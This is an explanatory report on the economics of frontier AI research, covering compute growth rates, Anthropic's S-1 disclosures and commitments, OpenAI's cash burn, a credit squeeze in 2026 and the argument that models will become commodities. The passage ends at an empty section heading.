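# Would AGI development slow if firms lost the incentive to invest in compute and research staff?

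## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. No company sells it yet, but a small group, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, builds today's most capable models (the "frontier") and hopes to build AGI. These companies need researchers and compute, the processing that AI chips do. Most of the money for both comes from investors and parent companies that expect to profit. The claim is that progress toward AGI would slow, or even stop, if these funders no longer expected a profit.

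Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a careful version of the claim in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. They describe the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres as a bet on uncertain returns. If the investments "fail to generate revenue", they write, companies may sharply cut spending on training models with ever more compute. Growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and further gains in capability would depend more on better algorithms.

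They attach no probability to this. They judge that chip production and energy supply could probably support current growth until 2030, but that nobody knows whether investment will continue at similar levels. They also draw on four scenarios for 2030 from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). A significant drop in AI investment could cause the scenario in which progress stalls, and lower returns for investors contribute to the one in which it slows. Both scenarios also have technical causes, such as diminishing returns from larger training runs, so neither isolates the effect of losing funding.

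### Four links

The claim is really a chain of four smaller ones.

1. Expected returns set budgets. When investors and boards expect less profit from AI, companies spend less on developing it.
2. Budgets buy compute and staff. Less money means fewer chips and fewer researchers.
3. Compute and staff produce capability. With less of both, models improve more slowly.
4. Nobody else replaces the lost money. No government, philanthropist or more patient company steps in with a comparable sum.

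All four conditions have to hold, and each can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Economists express the degree as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. Suppose, for illustration, that budgets fall by 0.5% for every 1% fall in expected returns, that compute and staff fall by 0.8% for every 1% fall in budgets, and that the pace of progress falls by 0.5% for every 1% fall in compute and staff. Multiplying these gives 0.2, so a 10% fall in expected returns slows progress by 2%. If another funder covers half the gap, the slowdown is 1%. If any one of the elasticities is close to zero, the slowdown is too, even if the others are large, so a sceptic needs to refute only one of the four conditions.

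Small changes in investment may be a poor guide to a crash. Slower progress would also disappoint investors and lead to further budget cuts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss this feedback between returns, compute and capability in *From AGI to ASI*, and consider it hard to predict. They are writing about the path from AGI to superintelligence, but the economics look much the same on the way to AGI. They argue that the cost of progress may become a major bottleneck if progress comes solely from scaling, but may matter little if it comes mainly from new ideas.

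### A lab with a hundred chips

A hypothetical lab rents 100 chips. On an ordinary day, 50 of them run finished models to answer customers' requests, which is called inference. Another 45 run experiments. They test new methods on small models, generate artificial training data and train models that the lab will never release. The last 5 carry out the final training run, which produces the model the lab releases.

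The proportions are roughly OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the company's 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, it puts the share at 12.3% and 22.6%, with wide margins of error.

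The 50 chips that do not serve customers are the lab's research compute. "Training compute", the most commonly quoted figure, covers only the final run, which uses 5 of the 100 chips. Training compute can fall while research compute grows. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, while its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

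Now suppose the lab's researchers make algorithmic progress by finding a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute. The 5 chips now do the work of 15, so the lab's effective compute for training (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it) has tripled without the lab buying more chips.

If instead half the customers leave, twenty-five chips fall idle, but the lab still owes rent on them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes multi-billion-dollar commitments that would bind Anthropic in the same way. The lab could use the idle chips for experiments, so a collapse in revenue might even increase research compute for a while. Research compute would fall later, when the contracts ended or the cash ran out.

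### What a loss of investment would interrupt

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Bengio and colleagues give that rate in their 2026 report, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, still shows it. At that pace compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate. The periods do not match exactly, so the split is rough, but it is good enough to distinguish a lower level of spending from slower growth in spending, which discussions of an "AI bust" often confuse. The table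 applies Epoch AI's rates to four paths for the budget of the largest training run.

| Spending on the largest run | Yearly growth in its compute | Compute after three years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 3.5-fold a year | about 5× | about 125 |
| Stays flat | about 1.5× | about 3.3 |
| Halves once, then stays flat | about 1.5× after the cut | about 1.7 |
| Halves every year | about 0.75× | about 0.4 |

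The big drop is between the first row and the second. Investors would not have to withdraw a cent to end the fivefold trend. They would only have to stop adding money, and a one-off cut by half on top of that would matter much less. (Even the flat row may be optimistic, since it assumes that chips keep improving, and chipmakers pay for better designs partly out of the same boom.)

AI can still progress if spending stays flat. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that constant capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centres, can enlarge the total stock of compute for years, because last year's chips keep working. The same analysis gives a reason to expect slower growth even if confidence in AI holds. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it, probably 15–20%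 at the end of 2025, and that share cannot keep rising forever. Once they can grow only as fast as the supply, quadrupling their compute every year would require the industry's capital expenditure to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. A slowdown in compute growth late in the decade would therefore not be enough to show that firms had lost the incentive to invest.

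### Slowing is not stalling

A slowdown would delay AGI, while a stall would mean the present route never reaches it. Bengio and colleagues nearly blur the two when they describe a potential ceiling on capability progress and then gains that continue through better algorithms.

Genewein and colleagues break the yearly growth of effective compute into better hardware (about 1.5-fold), rising investment (2.5-fold) and more efficient algorithms (3-fold). They round the product, about 11, down to 10. Without the growth in investment, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year. On this accounting, flat spending would cause a marked slowdown but nothing like a halt.

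But the accounting treats the threefold gain from algorithms as independent of budgets, even though the experiments that lead to better algorithms use 45 of the lab's hundred chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. They derive that growth in AI's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, is proportional to growth in compute. If they are right, losing the growth in investment would take away much more than the factor of 2.5. The claim probably depends most on whether discovering better methods takes ever more compute.

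### One company, the whole industry and the stock market

If a single company cuts back, its rivals can use its chips and hire its researchers. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has rented an entire data centre, Colossus 1, to its rival Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the capacity of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and that the deal, which includes part of a second site, costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI was not giving up, and planned to expand the second site at the same time, but the deal shows how quickly capacity can move to the company that values it most. For the claim to be true, therefore, most or all of the industry would have to lose the incentive at about the same time. Even then, falling prices would partly offset the cuts. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in the early months of 2026 as demand grew. If demand collapsed, the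 price would presumably fall, and each dollar still spent would buy more computing than before.

Falling share prices are weaker evidence than they seem that firms have lost the incentive to invest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost $1 trillion in value at the end of October 2026. The article adds that five technology giants were on course to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure that year, and this high spending was one of the shareholders' worries. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, links another selloff a week later to American voters' overwhelming rejection of data centres two days earlier. The S&P 500, a broader index, fell 4.4%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off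 in months*.

Share prices can still affect budgets through fundraising. A company that pays for data centres out of its own cash can ignore a brief fall in its share price, but the largest spenders rely on that cash less than they did. Veiga (2026), in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, was raising $80 billion by selling shares and that Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds. If the shares fall far enough, selling them becomes an expensive way to pay for chips. Capital expenditure is only a rough guide to research budgets, because the five leading labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of what they used served customers.

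### Slowdowns with other causes

Laws and voluntary decisions by companies can also slow AI, but we can learn little from those cases about what would happen if firms lost the incentive to invest. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines a legal cap on compute by counting how many known improvements in AI methods researchers could have developed under it, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. We can't assume the same of a funding collapse. A company under a cap still wants better methods, perhaps more than before, and can pay for as many permitted experiments as it likes, whereas a company that no longer expects a profit pays for fewer experiments of every size and fewer people to design them.

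Slowdowns for safety also leave the financial incentive in place. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. The profit motive is an obstacle to such slowdowns. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said in September that development needed to slow, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition and profit among the obstacles.

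A lost incentive would remove that obstacle and would probably be harder to reverse than a pause. A lab that pauses keeps its staff, chips and investors and can start again within weeks, but after an investment bust it may have to find all of them again.

Political restrictions can also reduce the incentive to invest. The Trump administration forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, and a company earns nothing from a model it cannot sell. Limits on data centres also lower investors' expected returns.

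## What does frontier research cost, and who pays for it?

Outsiders had to guess what a frontier lab spends on research until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document in which a US company discloses its finances before selling shares to the public. A week later it added third-quarter figures. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so its numbers come from leaks to the press. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI are parts of larger companies, which makes their research budgets harder to see.

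### Anthropic's accounts

Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

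Anthropic's research budget, salaries included, was probably $9.7 billion, or 57% of its operating costs. Kahn attributes that whole sum to computing and infrastructure for research, separate from the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers, but it is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. If $9.7 billion is the full research budget, about $6.5 billion of it went to compute and about $3.2 billion to researchers and everything else they need.

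Anthropic's compute bill rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Revenue grew more slowly, by 47% to $17.0 billion, after growing 144% in the quarter before. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from about $2.08 to about $1.70, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

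The far larger losses in some headlines, $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, are mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as an expense, though it paid out no cash.

Cash figures give a better idea of who has been paying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. This means investors have paid for about $10 billion of its costs so far, and customers for nearly all the rest. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic produced about $3.45 billion more cash than it used. A company in this position could continue research at about the present scale if it lost its investors, but not if it lost its customers.

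### $900 billion of promises

Anthropic plans to grow far beyond its present scale, and it has to order compute years before it knows whether customers will want it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the latest total of these commitments, $900.9 billion, from an amendment of November 10. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the $900.9 billion is for compute and the infrastructure around it.

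Most press totals are smaller. Some, including KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, written by Reuters journalists, and Parekh's *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026), are based on only a draft of the filing. Others count only some of the contracts. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) adds up the minimum payments to three suppliers, while Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives an upper limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) has the fullest breakdown.

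| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud services from all major suppliers, without chip leases |
| $518 billion | KSL | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, from the September draft |
| up to $567 billion | Forlini | Planned spending on compute, as an upper limit |
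| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment |
| up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud services plus chip leases |
| up to $750 billion | Parekh | A similar sum from a draft, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| about $800 billion | Downing, Mowshowitz | Compute commitments in the October filing, rounded |
| $895.4 billion | Radar Digital | All purchase commitments and leases, including some from October and leases that have not started |
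| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, updated on November 10 |

The November totals exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic could avoid only part of the $895.4 billion if it no longer wanted the compute. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of it belongs to agreements that carry a right of termination or that start only under certain conditions, such as a supplier finding financing. The other 76% is firm. KSL puts the firm share at 80% and Tully at 70%, each for a smaller total. The firm share was about 94% for the $69.8 billion then due within a year, since only $4.3 billion of that belonged to the looser agreements.

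Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is easier to end than most. It could be worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rent is $15 billion a year, more than the entire $4.3 billion, so Anthropic must be counting this contract in some other way, perhaps only up to the end of the notice period.

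Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it owes its suppliers. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of June. It owes suppliers more than six times that amount in a single year.

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considered possible, so that it could still pay its bills if demand fell short.

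By a rough calculation, Anthropic could cover its $452 billion of commitments even if its revenue stopped growing at the third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, and it received no further investment. Customers would pay it about $290 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In November it raised more than $100 billion by selling shares. These sources total about $535 billion. After the commitments, that leaves about $20 billion a year for staff and everything else, close to what the company spends on them now.

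Anthropic could just about pay for the compute it has ordered, which would cost an average of $106 billion a year, more than two and a half times its current spending. Research compute could therefore keep growing for years after investors lost interest. But this calculation leaves out contracts without a fixed price and assumes that lenders would not withdraw the credit line. If revenue halved, Anthropic would be about $60 billion short before paying salaries.

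### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI could not pass a similar test. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from The Information and most of its others from the *Financial Times*. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating loss since its founding.

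| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.35 |
| Latest fundraising | more than $100 billion, completed in November | $20 billion, still open in early December |
| Company's value | $1.4 trillion on the stock market | $1.25 trillion sought from investors |

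The forecast for 2027 depends on OpenAI's revenue tripling, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. With an expected cash burn of $40 billion, that implies spending of around $145 billion. If revenue only doubled and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn $75 billion.

OpenAI told investors in July that it expected to use $278 billion more cash than it produced between 2026 and 2030. The Next Web had earlier compared a projected compute bill of $856 billion with a previous plan for $600 billion. Subtracting the newer forecasts for 2026 and 2027 from the July total suggests that about $190 billion of the shortfall, more than two thirds, would come after 2027. The split is approximate because the forecasts date from different months, but OpenAI clearly needs investors to stay confident until the end of the decade.

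OpenAI was already having trouble with investors. It scaled back its funding round to $20 billion, enough to cover about six months of its expected 2027 cash burn, and then gave investors more time to decide. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward AI improved quickly. A third, who owns shares in both companies, said of their valuations, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

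Commercial returns therefore differ so much between firms that an industry average would tell us little about research. A moderate loss of confidence could force OpenAI to cut while Anthropic kept growing and took over some of its chips and researchers. (Why investors accept losses on this scale at all is a separate matter, which depends on what they think AGI would be worth.)

### Customers, shareholders, cloud companies and lenders

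Based on third-quarter figures, customers cover about 97% of Anthropic's operating costs and 43% of OpenAI's. Shareholders have to provide most of the rest. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion from a group led by the investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital (Anthropic, 2026). Six months later, the stock market valued it at about 50% more.

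Large cloud companies buy most of the chips that both labs use and rent them out. Anthropic's own capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, because suppliers had paid for the buildings and hardware. The suppliers' spending is part of the roughly $828 billion that five technology giants were on course to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Adding the labs' compute bills to that total would count some spending twice, because the rent that Anthropic pays to Google goes toward the cost of the same chips.

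Most of the giants built their fortunes on other businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and office software. Profits from those businesses are the steadiest source of money for AI, because they would continue even if every AI product failed. They fund research at Google DeepMind and Meta, but they no longer cover everything the giants want to build. Besides Alphabet's share sale and Amazon's bonds, Radar Digital lists a plan by Meta to sell up to $95 billion in shares to finance AI.

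The companies that invest in AI developers often sell them compute too. In April Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's compute over a decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The chipmaker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply compute worth more than $20 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors of Anthropic, which the company lists as a risk.

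This makes the sources of money less independent than they look. SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the autumn, which Parekh attributes to its AI business. That business's income includes rent from Anthropic. If Anthropic ended the contract, SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in rent and have less to spend on its own models. A supplier that owns Anthropic shares and had counted on Anthropic's growth might lose a customer at the same time as its shares fell.

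Lenders also fund frontier research. Anthropic increasingly leases chips directly and has them installed in data centres that serve only Anthropic. Its leases of equipment connected with the chip designer Broadcom total about $161 billion, and most cannot be cancelled. Somebody has to borrow the money to buy that hardware, and lenders are wary of a young company they have never seen go through a downturn. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google, which both profit from wider use of Google's AI chips (TPUs), agree to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or the data-centre company Fluidstack stops paying. This makes the borrowing cheaper, although neither Broadcom nor Google has provided the money. A default by Anthropic would therefore also hurt Google, one of the few companies able to continue frontier research without outside investors.

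### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Lenders were the first of these funders to pull back. AI companies and their suppliers issued $113 billion of debt in June 2026 and $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%. In October, Axios reported that banks were tightening their lending (*Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects from economic reality*). Investors also sold off CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them to labs and other customers.

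Two months of data are too few to establish a trend, because a few very large deals can dominate a single month, and a company that borrowed heavily in June may need less in September. The fall still matters because it shows that borrowing can shrink faster than other sources of funding, such as cloud companies' profits, which do not drop by four fifths in a quarter.

The squeeze did not cut off funding entirely, and it affected the two labs very differently. Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record in November. In December, OpenAI was still short of commitments for a much smaller sum. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Both companies plan to use debt markets to finance their growth.

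A credit squeeze can hurt even a lab with plenty of cash, because its suppliers need loans. Anthropic warns investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build data centres, and that if loans become unavailable or more expensive, the compute may arrive late, in smaller amounts or never. Anthropic would then get less compute even though it still had the money and the wish to do research. The effect on research would be delayed by a year or more, since the data centres now in trouble are mostly ones that were due to open later.

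### Which spending falls first?

A lab in difficulty has to keep paying for its firm contracts, so it cuts other spending, and compute on short contracts is the easiest to drop. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on such compute in the third quarter. That was about half of its compute bill, but it bought less than half of its compute because the price was high. The company already intends to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity. In a crisis, it could let the short contracts lapse within months and give SpaceXAI notice as well.

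If a lab cut its compute but protected its paying customers, the loss would fall mostly on research. Suppose the earlier hypothetical lab, which rents 50 chips for customers and 50 for research, has 30 of its 100 chips on short contracts. If it gave up those 30 and kept serving every customer, its total compute would fall by 30%, but its research compute would fall by 60%, from 50 chips to 20.

Staff costs can fall almost as fast. A lab can freeze hiring in a day and dismiss people within weeks. Costs may also fall without any decision by the lab, because AI companies pay researchers partly in shares. When the share price falls, so does the value of their pay, and some will leave for companies whose shares are doing better.

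Spending on data centres takes the longest to fall. A cloud company can stop signing new contracts at once, but it will usually finish a half-built site because an unfinished building earns nothing. Once the chips are installed, somebody will use them. The people and experiments that turn this capacity into better models are the easiest to cut.

A lab that loses customers can use the freed chips for experiments for a while. If its customers stay but its investors lose patience, it may be tempted to move chips from experiments to serving customers. Without any research, Anthropic would have made about $9 billion in the first half of 2026 instead of losing $693 million. It could have kept making such profits until rivals with better models took its customers. Shareholders who wanted quick returns might demand this, but they would struggle to force it on the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes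 on most matters according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

None of this had visibly happened at either lab by early December 2026. Josh You estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was still growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's spending had sped up in the second half of the year, even as the credit squeeze changed what lenders were willing to finance. Anthropic delayed training its next model for safety reasons, and had well over $100 billion in the bank when it did. SpaceXAI came closest to cutting back when it rented out Colossus 1, but it was training its next model, Grok 5, at the second site at the time.

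That is weak evidence that research would survive a longer financial squeeze. OpenAI was spending money it had raised earlier, and Anthropic had just raised more than anyone before it. A missed funding round would affect research only once the cash from the previous round ran low.

### When overbuilding makes compute cheap

If demand falls after the cloud companies have built for a boom, they will own more chips than they can rent out. They will have already paid for the chips, so any rent that more than covers electricity and upkeep is better than leaving them idle, and prices could fall a long way. If a lab's compute budget shrinks by 40% and the hourly price of a chip halves, the lab can afford 20% more compute than before the crash.

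Only a lab that isn't locked into existing contracts can benefit from cheaper compute. If a lab had committed three quarters of its old budget to suppliers at the old price, a 40% budget cut would leave it unable to meet those commitments, and other buyers would get the cheaper chips. In late 2026 Anthropic was saving money by signing long contracts, because short-term compute cost more. In a glut, short-term compute would become the cheaper option. The company that had secured the most compute would then be paying the most for it, and a rival with some cash and few commitments could undercut it.

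The signs of a glut were mixed. Reporters described unsold servers and falling rental rates in the autumn of 2026, but in early November Anthropic still described short-term compute as significantly more expensive than compute under its long contracts. Both can be true if the unsold machines were older models or in the wrong places, or if prices began to fall only toward the end of the year.

Cheap compute would also be temporary. Low rental prices discourage firms from ordering new chips, so the stock stops growing and slowly wears out. For perhaps two or three years, the surviving labs could run more experiments than their budgets would previously have covered. After that, they would need someone to pay full price for new data centres.

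## Why do firms invest in frontier research, and what would remove the reason?

A company that pays full price for a new data centre must expect to get something back. Frontier labs have three commercial motives for the research that goes on inside. They want to profit from the products they sell today, they hope for a far larger prize if they are first to build AGI, and they fear losing customers to a rival with a better model. (Some people would pay for AGI without hoping for a profit, but whether they would pay enough is a separate question.)

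Labs do research mainly for the profits they expect it to bring later. Their current profits come from running existing models, and Anthropic would have made more money in the first half of 2026 if it had done no research.

Some of these expectations are enormous. The blogger abundanist points out in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that SpaceX told investors its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion, with about 80% of that in enterprise applications. The world spends only $5–6 trillion on IT and software, so abundanist concludes that the rest must be the wages of office workers whom AI would replace. Abundanist considers this windfall illusory, but investors only have to believe in it to keep paying. They could also stop believing in it without any change in the technology.

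### Why a lab may keep spending at a loss

Suppose a lab's research will cost $90 billion over the next three years. Its existing customers are worth $60 billion in future profits, but only if it keeps up with its rivals. It also has a 10% chance of being first to AGI, which would be worth $2 trillion. (All these numbers are invented.) That chance is worth $200 billion, so on average the lab gains $170 billion by continuing. It may still make a loss in all three years, and it probably won't be first to AGI.

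| Situation | Value of the chance | Value of customers kept | Research still to pay for | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of $2 trillion | $200 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion | +$170 billion |
| Prize of $500 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion | +$20 billion |
| Prize of $500 billion, customers bring no profit | $50 billion | $0 | $90 billion | −$40 billion |
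| The same, after the lab has spent $60 billion | $50 billion | $0 | $30 billion | +$20 billion |

Cutting the prize by three quarters does not stop this lab, because it would lose its customers if it gave up. It stops only if the customers also bring no profit. If both happen two years later, after the lab has spent $60 billion, it has good reason to continue even though it would not start today. It cannot recover the $60 billion, so it compares a chance worth $50 billion with the $30 billion it has left to spend.

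A lab's expected return also depends on whether its rivals keep investing. If one rival gives up and our lab's chance of the prize rises from 10% to 20%, the expected loss of $40 billion in the third row becomes an expected gain of $10 billion. Each lab that leaves makes investment more attractive to those that remain, so the industry is unlikely to lose its incentive one company at a time.

The example assumes that investors care only about the average outcome. This may be nearly true of shareholders, since they would share in the prize. Lenders earn only interest, however large the prize is, so they care much more about whether the lab's present business can repay them.

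### The commodity argument

Firms will no longer profit from being ahead if AI models become commodities, meaning that customers choose by price because every seller's model is much the same. Narayanan and Kapur set out this argument in full in *Up the Stack*, although they think the labs will probably avoid this outcome.

One argument starts from an idea in economics called the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two labs sell equally good models and answering a request costs each of them 4 cents. If one charges 10 cents, the other can take its customers by charging 9. The first then charges 8, and so on until both charge 4. At that price, the labs recover the cost of running their models but none of what they spent developing them.

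In most industries something stops the price war early. Narayanan and Kapur go through the usual obstacles and find almost none of them in AI:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar quality, and customers can check this on hundreds of benchmarks.
- New methods spread quickly, so the labs have similar costs.
- A lab can serve customers almost anywhere, while a railway often had its own region to itself.
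- Routing software lets customers switch models with little effort.
- The labs could hardly agree to keep prices high, because slightly weaker models would undercut them.

High volume would not easily make up for thin margins. Companies may invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that the industry would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year to earn that back within five years at a net margin of 5%. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy. Their calculation is probably too pessimistic, because companies normally deduct depreciation on their chips and buildings when calculating net margin, so a company with a 5% margin has already earned back that year's share of the investment.

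History gives the argument some support. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as profit, even though businesses of all kinds depend on them. Railways, electricity companies and telephone companies also captured little of the value they created. Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes this more to regulation than to competition. If he is right, these industries are weaker evidence about AI, which governments do not regulate in the same way.

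Distillation makes the leader's position worse. A rival can train a model on the outputs of the leader's model for a fraction of the original's development cost, then charge less for it or give it away. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, the blogger thomaaaskirk argues that the leading labs can keep their high margins only by improving constantly, so that customers already want the next model by the time rivals have copied the last one. thomaaaskirk expects US restrictions on powerful new models to slow progress and let the copies catch up.

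Slower progress may therefore cause the loss of profits rather than result from it. Narayanan and Kapur expect margins to collapse only after the labs leave what they call the upgrade treadmill, on which each lab must keep paying for larger training runs to stay competitive. But if investors become convinced beforehand that nobody will make money once progress slows, they have less reason to fund those training runs now.

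### How the labs could escape

Narayanan and Kapur's own answer is that the labs can move beyond selling bare models. Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave. AI labs are trying to copy them. ChatGPT, a finished product, has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an assistant that works alongside a company's teams somewhat as an employee would. A lab that sells "digital workers" competes for the money companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software.

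Such products can also tie customers to one supplier. An assistant that has spent two years learning how a company works is hard to replace, even if a rival's model is just as good. Some users also become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after ChatGPT users complained about losing it. But these ties may not be strong enough to keep customers. Large customers can insist on the right to take their data elsewhere. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already pay for. OpenAI's attempt to build a marketplace around ChatGPT failed.

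Customer lock-in protects the labs' profits more than their research. Customers who cannot easily switch will accept the second-best model, so a lab with enough of them could do less research. For now, labs still need better models to win those customers, who won't buy a digital worker that can't do the job.

A lab could also prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it in-house. thomaaaskirk expects Anthropic to do this and thinks the model could help the company build the next one faster, so its lead might grow until it won most of the market. But a lab earns nothing directly from a model it does not sell, so its investors would need more patience.

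The simplest reply is that the predicted squeeze had not happened. thomaaaskirk cites estimates that Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than its costs and that it kept about 70% of revenue after paying for compute. Those estimates predate the third quarter of 2026, when its compute bill grew faster than its revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects margins to stay high because compute is scarce. Narayanan and Kapur think new data centres and better algorithms will end the scarcity, and we can't infer much about prices in a glut from a period of scarcity.

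The commodity argument therefore applies most strongly to a company that sells only access to a model. If models do become commodities, that company would lose most of the profit on today's products and also most of its fear of losing customers, because customers who bring no profit are not worth keeping. The hope of a prize would weaken less, because a lab that reached AGI first might use it to run its own businesses or to stay permanently ahead, and price competition among today's models would not rule that out.

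### How much of the speed comes from the race?

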